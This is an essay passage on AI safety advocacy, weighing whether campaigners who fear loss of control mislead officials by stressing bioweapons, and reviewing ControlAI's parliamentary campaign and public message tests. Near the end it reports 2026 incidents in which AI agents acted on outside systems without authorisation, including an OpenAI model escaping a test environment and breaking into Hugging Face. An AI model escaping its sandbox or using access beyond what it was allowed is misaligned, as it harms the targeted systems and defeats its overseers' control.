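Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views about the dangers of AI or the advantages of slowing down. He linked to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), which he had written the week before because several people had asked where he stood. It says that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared, and that a lasting, global and enforced pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce risk more than even very good scaling policies. But he thought such a pause would be costly and hard to achieve, and that a pause on large training runs in the West alone might backfire. Chips would keep accumulating, so development could catch up faster later, and some work would move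 to countries with laxer rules.

Christiano estimated that very good policies, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He added that people could still reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it imposes a 1% risk of extinction, so the policies' name might be wrong.

Leahy and Alfour had said that anyone who thought a saner world would stop could very easily prove them wrong by writing it down. Christiano had come close to doing so. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also states that voluntary commitments will probably be insufficient, and in *We're Not Ready*, published the same month, Karnofsky called for a global pause on the condition that everyone shared his views. The written record on scaling policies was therefore more candid than their essay suggests. Some of this candour came in response to pressure, since Karnofsky too says that people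 had asked him to be explicit. An official who heard only the phrase "responsible scaling" would not have learned about any of these views.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who said he was friendly with many of the groups under attack, argued that Leahy and Alfour had attributed beliefs to people who didn't hold them. He said they had conflated a pause on training larger models with a halt to all progress, including better chips and algorithms. If only training stops, companies may be able to jump ahead when the pause ends. Working out which kind of pause would be better than a well-run scaling policy is a hard technical problem, and Greenblatt thought this was a major reason people didn't simply call for a pause.

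Greenblatt also thought that many of these people expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. He guessed that scaling policies could bring it below 5%, partly by stopping development where necessary, if a regulator required them and companies implemented them well. Someone with these views can be very frightened of AI and still sincerely reject the sentence that Leahy and Alfour wanted everyone to sign. Greenblatt did agree that people and companies should state their views on the risk clearly, and he called it "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to stay respectable and gain power.

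One of Christiano's colleagues at ARC objected to the accusation of bad faith. The colleague wrote that nobody should make such an accusation without really strong evidence, because the accuser can then no longer take anything the other person says at face value, and the two can't look for the truth together. The essay offered very little evidence that Christiano was hiding anything.

This objection applies equally to the charge that bioweapons are a wedge. Once a critic decides that they are a pretext, every further warning about pathogens looks like part of it. Nothing the advocate says can then count in her favour, so the critic needs evidence that doesn't depend on her word.

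On the Effective Altruism Forum, the first commenter to reply to Leahy and Alfour said that they had described misleading people, which most people don't call lying. The commenter also defended arguing for a second-best policy, saying that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it can pass, unless they conceal their preference for $20 elsewhere. Another reader complained that the most popular comment was about word choice, while the question of whether people should say how worried they are went largely undiscussed. That seems a fair complaint about much of the thread.

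Critics also questioned the accusers' own candour. That October a truck circled London's Parliament Square playing a video of Christiano's estimates of the risk, with a slogan against responsible scaling on the back. ControlAI, the campaign behind it, was anonymous at first, though its website later named its director, Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a more serious complaint in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a dialogue with a policy worker in Washington. He says Alfour had earlier pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, on the grounds that public criticism made diplomacy with the company harder. The policy worker, who had spent about half a year at Conjecture, had heard a somewhat different account there. If Habryka is right, Alfour had recently favoured the kind of tact he now condemned.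 He may have changed his mind, and the essay's argument doesn't depend on who made it.

### From scaling policies to bioweapons

Eli Tyre agreed with nearly everything in Leahy and Alfour's essay except its framing. A few months earlier, while helping to evaluate a grant, he had spoken to several people in or near policy jobs. He came away thinking that many people in AI governance say things they believe but leave out other important beliefs that sound too extreme. His main example was the argument that frontier models should be regulated because they could be used to develop bioweapons that would kill a large part of humanity. He thought most people who made this argument did see such weapons as a real risk within fifteen years.

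Tyre describes the practice that critics suspect more directly than any other insider. But he names nobody, says he is far from the centre of AI policy, and thinks the advocates he describes mean what they say about biology. In his view, the practice becomes a lie if they are asked directly about an AI takeover and imply a lower risk than they privately believe in. He guesses that many of them would do this, but admits he has no specific evidence.

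Another commenter offered a possible case from a Senate hearing, where Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI and when they might arrive. The first two played the possibility down. The third, Jason Matheny of RAND, said he didn't know. The commenter thought this counted as a lie by Tyre's standard. Tyre wasn't sure, but he thought the answer was misleading at best if Matheny believed what Tyre supposed he did. Someone who had watched the recording replied that the senator had ended by asking about timing, to which "I don't know" is a reasonable answer. A fourth person thought Matheny had avoided the subject, which is hiding a view rather than lying about it, and Matheny's defender largely came to agree. They couldn't settle the question because none of them could show what Matheny believed.

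The policy worker in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* admitted that they found it hard to talk about AI takeover and extinction, because the ideas take a long time to explain and are many steps removed from the policies under discussion. They were often tempted to mention extinction briefly and then concentrate on whatever was closest to the policy and still true, usually misuse by terrorists and foreign adversaries, or the prospect of AI that could help with bioweapons and cyberattacks within a few years. They accepted that advocates who do this are "systematically misleading people" about how worried they are.

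This is good evidence that at least one person in Washington felt drawn to arguments about biology because listeners could follow them. It doesn't show a hidden plan, since the larger fear is still mentioned. The policy worker was also troubled by tone. An advocate who says that AI has immense potential and immense risks says nothing false, but doesn't sound like someone who thinks we might all die. Officials may then put the words "catastrophic risk" in a press release without believing that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe.

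There was little evidence that candour would have done the advocates much harm. The policy worker had heard second-hand that one congressional office took somebody less seriously after they raised extinction, and some staffers had advised against raising the subject without giving examples. Wasil's meetings, described earlier, had gone better.

A commenter on Christiano's post applied the same consideration to the order of a list of dangerous capabilities. The commenter had promoted testing for autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running, but thought it might be a poor first item because most audiences would find it improbable and "a bit science-fiction-y". The commenter deferred to people who understood politics better, and nothing in the thread shows that anyone reordered a list as a result.

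Habryka didn't mind advocates leaving out a long explanation. When he tried to explain his own work to contractors, they often mistook it for something more familiar. He objected to people who asked others to conceal their friendships, affiliations or beliefs, because outsiders who discover the concealment can't tell how far it goes. He feared they would then distrust the whole movement, including the people who had been open.

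### Lying, misleading and choosing what to stress

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the usual definition of lying requires the speaker to make a statement she believes to be false. She can do this without words. The entry cites a Californian case in which the court took a man's silence as a negative answer and convicted him of perjury. But she must assert something, so an advocate who talks about pathogens and believes everything she says hasn't lied by this definition.

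She may still have misled her listener. *What counts as a lie?* gives the example of someone who wants to get out of a friend's comedy show. He is lying if he says he's busy when he isn't. If he plays up a minor errand so that the friend concludes he is busy, he has said nothing false but still hasn't been honest. *On lies and liars* drops this distinction and considers only whether a person predictably makes others "more wrong over time". Leahy and Alfour's definition is similarly broad.

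A broad definition of lying is useful for deciding whom to rely on, but it covers far too much. One of Leahy and Alfour's readers made this point by drawing on Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied how speakers convey more than their words mean. Someone who takes an iron supplement once a week and never mentions it predictably leaves other people with a false belief, but no one would call that a lie. Listeners expect to hear what is relevant to the conversation, so a speaker misleads them by omission when she leaves out something they would count on her to mention. They wouldn't count on hearing about her iron supplement, but in a discussion of how dangerous AI might be, they probably would count on her to mention a danger she considers far more likely than the one under discussion.

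Coalitions complicate this dispute, because their members often agree on a policy for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such arrangements incompletely theorised agreements. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed them as a way for people worried about AI's present harms to work with people worried about its long-term dangers. Each side would support selected policies for its own reasons. For example, a biosecurity group and a group that fears loss of control over AI could both back safety tests before release, and neither would have to convert the other or explain all its beliefs.

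That is a good defence of ordinary coalitions, in which each partner acts on its own reason. It doesn't extend as well to an advocate using a wedge, who supplies the other party's reason and withholds her own. Partners who agree only on the text of a rule may also disagree about when it should end. If the tests show no biological danger for three years in a row, the biosecurity group may be content to drop them while its partner wants to continue.

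Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people must believe the arguments they offer in politics. John Rawls thought that citizens should justify laws to one another with reasons that others could reasonably accept. He also allowed them to argue from premises they didn't share, provided they were sincere and said openly that the premises weren't theirs. An atheist, for example, could show a believer that the believer's own faith supports toleration. Micah Schwartzman has defended a duty of sincerity, under which citizens should believe that the public reasons they give are sufficient to justify the law. On this view, an advocate who is motivated by fear of losing control of AI may still offer the danger of bioweapons as the justification for a measure, but only if she thinks that danger would justify it by itself.

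Jon Elster made a case for tolerating some insincerity. He argued that people who have to give public-spirited reasons tend to end up making more public-spirited proposals, whatever their motives, and he called this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Listeners can then judge the argument without judging the speaker's motives, which works well when they can check the argument themselves. In 2023 part of the biological evidence was confidential, so officials had to rely on the people presenting it, and the advocates' other beliefs were relevant to how much officials should trust them.

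### An advocate with two fears

To see when silence matters, suppose an advocate puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI-aided biology at 1% and from loss of control at 15%, with no overlap between the two. She meets an official and talks only about biology.

They discuss two measures. DNA screening would halve the biological danger and do nothing about the other. Licences for frontier models would cut each danger by a fifth. The official treats one point of cost as equal to one percentage point of risk, so he thinks a measure is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than it costs. He assumes that licensing will last two years, until developers can stop their models from helping with weapons. She wants it to last ten, because she expects the control problem to take that long to solve. Each year of licensing costs 0.05 points, and the extra eight years would not reduce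 the biological danger.

| | Cut in biological risk | Cut in loss-of-control risk | Cost he expects | Cost she intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 0.5 points | none | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Licensing | 0.2 points | 3 points | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

The official compares screening's benefit of 0.5 with its cost of 0.1 and agrees to it. Hearing about the 15% wouldn't change either figure. He is wrong about what worries the advocate most, and Leahy and Alfour might call her a liar, but he would have made the same decision if she had told him.

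But he may think the 15% absurd and start to doubt her judgement about biology too. Screening would still be worthwhile unless he discounted her biological estimate by more than four-fifths. He has less reason to discount it if her case rests on published experiments instead of her authority.

With licensing, he sees a benefit of 0.2 and a cost of 0.1, and agrees again. This time her silence misleads him about something that matters, because the scheme she is working towards costs 0.5, more than the biological benefit can justify. She also fails Schwartzman's test.

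She might still have won him over by disclosing everything. If he gives her estimate for loss of control a weight *w*, from 0 (he ignores it) to 1 (he accepts it completely), the total benefit is 0.2 + 3*w*. That exceeds the cost of 0.5 when *w* is greater than 0.1, so he would then support ten years of licensing. On these figures, by staying silent about loss of control she gains only the support of officials who would give her estimate a weight of 0.1 or less, and they have the best reason to feel cheated later.

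If the bill says plainly that licensing will last ten years, an official who has heard only about biology compares 0.2 with 0.5 and refuses. The advocate's silence about the other danger no longer hides the burden of licensing from him, but it loses her the support of every official who would have taken that danger even a little seriously.

Whether she is honest also depends on what he asks. If he wants to know whether a measure would make an engineered pandemic less likely, an answer about biology is complete. If he asks how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe of any kind, "one per cent" is a lie, because her own figure is 16%. "I'd put the biological risk at about one per cent" is true, but he will probably take it for something close to her total. If he asks what worries her most and she says biology, she has lied, even if screening is the only measure on the table and the lie has no immediate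 effect.

Her published writing can partly solve this problem. If she has set out the 15% and her hopes for a ten-year scheme under her own name, and the official's aide includes both in the briefing, her silence in the meeting misleads nobody. If the aide never looks, the official is as mistaken as before, though it is harder to accuse her of concealment. An essay that describes only her fear would help less, since he could read it and still expect the rules to end after two years. Having published her views would not excuse a false answer if he asked her about them directly.

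The numbers are invented, and different numbers would change the thresholds. An advocate most needs to disclose the danger she isn't mentioning when her measure wouldn't be worthwhile without it.

### When solving the biological problem brings release forward

Most participants in this dispute assume that progress against biological misuse at least doesn't harm the larger cause. Wei Dai (2025), a long-standing writer on AI risk, gives a reason to doubt this in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Company leaders are unlikely to deploy a system, and officials are unlikely to allow it, while they can see that a legible problem remains unsolved. Illegible problems, which are obscure or hard to understand, don't hold them back. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

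Suppose leaders will release a very powerful AI system as soon as it reliably refuses to help terrorists, which will take until 2030, but nobody will know how to keep its aims safe until 2035. The world then faces five dangerous years, or seven if researchers finish the work on terrorism two years early. If someone gets the leaders to understand the problem with the system's aims, they will wait until 2035 to release it. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it, and that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe.

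Dai's examples of legible problems, given in reply to a reader, included refusing to help with terrorism, "like building bioweapons". This makes biology a risky lead argument for an advocate who mainly fears loss of control, even if it persuades everyone, because companies can solve the problem and then point to that success. Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4 partly fits, since the company had its weapons classifiers ready in time and never had to pause.

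Dai's argument is about solving problems, but its advice on what to say in public is nearly the same as Leahy and Alfour's. They wanted advocates to speak openly about the larger danger because they considered silence dishonest, while Dai wants people to explain it because leaders won't wait for a solution to a problem they can't see.

Several readers challenged the assumption that leaders delay releases over safety problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Others expected competition to push companies into releasing systems with obvious problems. Dai answered a similar objection by narrowing the claim to safety problems that are likely to delay a release. That keeps the argument consistent but makes it less relevant to biology now, because Anthropic's old policy tied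 release to biological safeguards and the February 2026 version binds the company less strictly.

Another commenter distrusted this form of reasoning, in which people shouldn't make a straightforward improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai replied that many in the movement already accept this reasoning when they say that researchers shouldn't make AI more capable. As the commenter noted, the comparison is imperfect, because building a more capable system directly creates a danger, while stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen removes one.

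Dai also anticipated a reply, which he attributes to Christiano, that solving the legible problem may be a step towards solving the illegible one. Researchers might have to learn to align today's models before they can align much stronger ones. This applies only partly to biological safeguards, because securing model weights also helps against misalignment, while weapons classifiers hardly help. A further objection was that problems often become legible just when researchers become able to run experiments on them, so it would be strange to stop working on them then.

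Dai's argument also applies to people who warn of extinction. In the comments he criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, for concentrating on takeover by misaligned systems. If someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, he writes, the public would see no reason left to hold back, even though many other problems would remain. Samin had made the same objection to leading with bioweapons, except that there the public would be reassured by a company filtering its training data.

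After reading *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, one person who had spent some time the previous month thinking about CBRN threats from AI reported caring slightly less about protecting against them. But Dai judged work on legible problems by its effect on existential risk, so the post gives someone who fears an ordinary engineered pandemic no reason to care less.

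## Campaigns that speak of extinction directly

Dai wanted people to explain the larger danger before leaders released systems they didn't understand. ControlAI, whose truck circled Parliament Square in 2023, now does this directly. Its staff email politicians they have never met, ask for a meeting and tell them that AI could cause human extinction. Wasil's meetings in 2023 suggested that congressional staff would listen to this warning, and ControlAI has since tried the approach on a much larger scale, mostly with legislators.

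### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. The group drafts policies to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It then tries to brief everyone involved in making law, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and asks each of them to take a public position. Most of the visible work so far has been private meetings with legislators. The group began this work in Britain in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts, and about three employees handle the briefings there.

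According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the group's staff describe the danger "without mincing words" and often meet lawmakers who have never heard of it. An unofficial *Cheat Sheet* for volunteers who meet legislators lists statistics to mention, including the 10–25% chance of civilisational catastrophe that it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive and the number of people who signed the 2023 extinction statement. None of the listed statistics concerns bioweapons. Volunteers also learn to try new arguments on legislative staffers, who are candid about what works, so even this campaign pays some attention to what will persuade lawmakers.

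After briefing a politician, ControlAI asks them to sign a short statement. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The signatories agree that specialised AI helps growth and public services but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They call on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

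*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. In Canada, a single employee had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. In the United States, the group had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices.

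Besides gathering signatures, the British campaign has led to action in Parliament. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. In March, Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. A ControlAI supporter had drafted the amendment with the organisation's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. The Commons hadn't considered the amendment by early May.

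### "Literally the easiest step"

Alfour, who had joined Leahy in attacking tactful advocates in 2023, devised the plan. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) claims that the plan's results prove those advocates wrong. By February, he writes, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. Before the campaign started, many experts had warned him that he couldn't talk to politicians about extinction or binding regulation, and some had recommended raising current issues instead.

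He divides advocacy into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. ControlAI mostly skips persuasion, which he calls "literally the easiest step", because people already care about staying alive. In his experience, most politicians had never heard that superintelligence might be possible or that it might kill them. Advocates who worried about the Overton window were therefore trying to overcome resistance without having done much to test whether it existed.

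Alfour uses the "spectre" in his title to mean the movement's habit of finding respectable alternatives to speaking of extinction directly. A technically minded person who fears extinction can take a safety job at an AI company or test models for an evaluation group. Someone interested in policy can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to officials. Alfour accepts that each choice is defensible, but thinks that because of them all, politicians and the public heard about the danger ten years late.

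Segerie, whose think tank also works to raise awareness, makes a similar diagnosis in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He says political will depends on the beliefs of some 100 to 1,000 people. In another version of the essay, *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, he estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about the risk. If he could give policymakers only five paragraphs, he would start with the real possibility of superintelligence.

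Widespread ignorance of loss of control helps the case for candour, but it doesn't show that candour works better than the alternatives. An official who has never heard of loss of control may also know little about AI and pathogens, and might respond just as well to a meeting about that risk.

Before ControlAI's briefings began, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said in its 2024 communications strategy that it wanted to shut down frontier AI development worldwide and would be blunt with policymakers, its main audience. Its president and its founder then wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Malo Bourgon of MIRI gave evidence at the Canadian parliamentary hearings that ControlAI says it helped bring about. One of Alfour's readers cited the book as evidence against him, arguing that many important people seemed to have read it and that if persuasion were easy,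 things would look very different by now.

### How much a signature proves

Nearly all the figures come from ControlAI or people close to it. lgonza and their co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and the two let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclose this and invite criticism, but nobody independent has checked the number of meetings.

The politicians who took part also chose to do so. ControlAI says it began by contacting all British lawmakers, roughly 1,400 in total, so about one in nine has had a meeting. People who accept an invitation to discuss extinction are probably readier to sign than those who delete the email, so the 48.5% success rate is weak evidence of how the rest would respond. And 48.5% of 160 meetings is fewer than 80 people, so on these figures dozens of the 125 signed by email or before their briefing had started.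 This is consistent with Alfour's view that persuasion is easy, but also with the simpler view that signing is easy.

lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year, against 87 for the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, and about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. ControlAI gained roughly 31 a year for each person it employed on the work, which they call more efficient than Zero Hour. But they estimate that Zero Hour had one or two such people, which gives 22 to 45 each, so the ranking depends on which number is right. The comparison suggests that ControlAI is good at collecting signatures. It can't show whether talk of extinction collects more of them than talk of pathogens would, because none of the eight campaigns was about AI and no comparison group heard a different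 argument.

A commenter on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* counted only 35 signatories among the 650 members of the House of Commons, then searched for what five of the signatories, picked at random, had said about AI. One had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres. Alfour replied that his essay was about advocates avoiding the subject and wasn't a full account of ControlAI's impact. Another commenter said that attention and information might be enough to get a vague statement signed, but a law that costs companies a lot of money requires persuasion. Alfour answered that he wants politicians to take a series of public steps, each harder than the last. The shutdown amendment is a harder step than the statement, though only 11 MPs sponsored it.

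lgonza and the co-author rate the statement as a demanding thing to sign. The wording makes that doubtful, since the sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said and the regulation is something Britain had already promised. The statement is also much milder than ControlAI's own aims, which include national bans on developing superintelligence and treaties modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The group publishes those aims and says it explains its solutions in meetings, so it isn't hiding them. But nobody should count 125 signatures as 125 votes for a ban.

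ControlAI has also been accused of using deepfakes as a wedge issue. The group started with short campaigns, partly to attract funding, including one for laws against deepfakes. Habryka, who had complained about Alfour's tact in 2023, called that campaign misleading. He guessed that ControlAI was acting in bad faith and really wanted the rules in order to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and asked which passages made deepfakes out to be worse than the group believed. The argument ended without settling the group's motive. ControlAI has since stopped campaigning on deepfakes, and it now talks about extinction more openly than almost anyone.

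### What moves the public

The campaign also reaches voters. By its own count, they have sent more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers through its website. The campaign and others in the movement have also taken an interest in online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on how to warn that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

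Message tests suggest that warnings of extinction motivate people less than warnings about other AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran on 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The researchers registered their plan in advance, gave people material to read about various AI harms, and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index is probably relative, because the leading harm scores exactly 100, so 14 shouldn't be read as the percentage of people who would act.

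Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, got a similar result from 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers think people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate a machine takeover to their own lives. They add that members of the safety movement may find this hard to believe because warnings of death worked on them.

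Neither result settles the question about bioweapons. A search found no experiment that compared a message about biological risk with one about loss of control. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, gives job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk as examples of harms to test, but doesn't mention pathogens. Warfare is the closest of these to bioweapons, and in the finished trial, reading about AI-enabled warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. An advocate who wants to use a narrower harm as a wedge could cite that result, but it concerns worry, and the trial was mainly designed to measure action.

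In 2026, NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran a tracking poll of an American panel recruited by random sampling. It found that 77% thought AI behaving in ways its developers didn't intend was already happening or likely, and 71% thought the same about people using AI to build weapons of mass destruction. The six-point gap doesn't mean much, because the weapons question covered more than biology and unintended behaviour can be as harmless as a wrong answer. Still, the poll doesn't support the idea that ordinary people can imagine only the misuse of AI.

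Poll results on loss of control also conflict. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, as reporting that public concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach, who works at the foundation, and his colleagues say that concern has held steady at around 60%. Differences in the polls' questions may explain the gap, but building a strategy on either trend would be unwise.

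Poor results with the public are compatible with ControlAI's success with politicians, because getting a stranger to join a movement is harder than getting a legislator to sign something at the end of a private meeting. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that the group's approach has worked on parliamentarians and objects only to using it on everyone else.

The alternative it recommends is the closest thing to a published wedge plan in this dispute. Its author, a technology founder new to AI safety, wants campaigners to organise people around data centres, children and jobs, because "narrow harms open wide doors". The plan is modelled on Britain's Online Safety Act, in which outrage over a child's death led to a broad system of regulation. Testing and incident reporting won this way would partly overlap with what frontier AI needs, though the author calls that the least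 proven part of the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues also hope that everyday concerns will create political demand for measures against the larger risks.

Both works are public, and their authors appear to think the everyday harms are real, so this isn't deceit. But neither recommends using bioweapons as the argument. Bioweapons would be a strange choice in 2026 for someone who wanted to stir up voters on behalf of other aims, because local anger about electricity and water is much more effective.

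Talking about extinction may carry a risk beyond ridicule. A man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the Discord server of PauseAI, a protest group, carried out a violent attack. After the attack, which PauseAI condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of how the movement had raised the alarm. One man's crime is poor evidence of how a message heard by millions affects people, but politicians will remember the attack.

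### The summer of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had acted on outside systems without authorisation. In the best-known case, which became public in July, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Campaigners who had spent years describing what a misaligned system might do could now cite an actual incident.

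Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) shows that such an example can make a warning of catastrophe more credible. Engagious, an American research firm, played scripts to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. In late July, the firm used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk stopped sounding like fearmongering to them.

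Engagious calls the effect sizeable but gives no scores or group sizes. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. The August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and replaced a complaint that AI makes people stupid with one that it is dehumanising. Those changes may have caused some of the improvement. The participants weren't politicians, though politicians have to face people like them at elections.

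The July groups supported all six policies in the script, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If these groups are typical, advocates don't need to invoke bioweapons or extinction to win public support for such measures, because worries about children, jobs and privacy are enough. Conservatives remained suspicious of "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce it.

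Specialists in biology noticed the change too. *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter about biosecurity and AI, led its 26 July issue with the break-in, which it called the one thing that week that should be getting all the attention. Biosecurity concerns about a new Claude model came second. The same issue reported that members of Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Bills usually take more than a few days to write, so the break-in may have helped this one without inspiring it.

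The later responses were mostly about control and speed. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", whose title refers to how fast companies develop AI and not to any weapon. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures would apply to a misaligned model as much as to one that helps terrorists. The federal guidance on agents that break out of their operators' controls followed in October. This sequence doesn't prove that the incidents caused each step.

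### From pathogens to break-ins

Trump's June order made cyber ability the test for government review, so biology had already lost its leading place in Washington before the Hugging Face break-in. *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, by the law firm Akin Gump, predicts that the order's main near-term effects on suppliers will be in frontier-model governance, cybersecurity review and government requests for access. The administration had planned to sign a first draft on 21 May but delayed it while officials argued about how to balance oversight and innovation. Cyberattacks happen every day, and they have some of the advantages that biology had in 2023, since they involve a recognisable crime and agencies already exist to deal with them.

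The incidents combined cyber risk with loss of control, because the agents hacked without permission. This makes the larger danger easier to explain, but it also lets officials treat it all as a network security problem. A government could respond by strengthening test environments and company defences without asking why the agents attacked anyone. Dai's warning about solving only the legible problem would then apply to cybersecurity too.

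State laws and the American testing center's remit still list biology as a risk, and it remains a serious concern whether or not it is politically useful. But Engagious' most successful script, as the firm summarises it, moves from jobs and children to an escaped model and then to catastrophe, without mentioning a pathogen.
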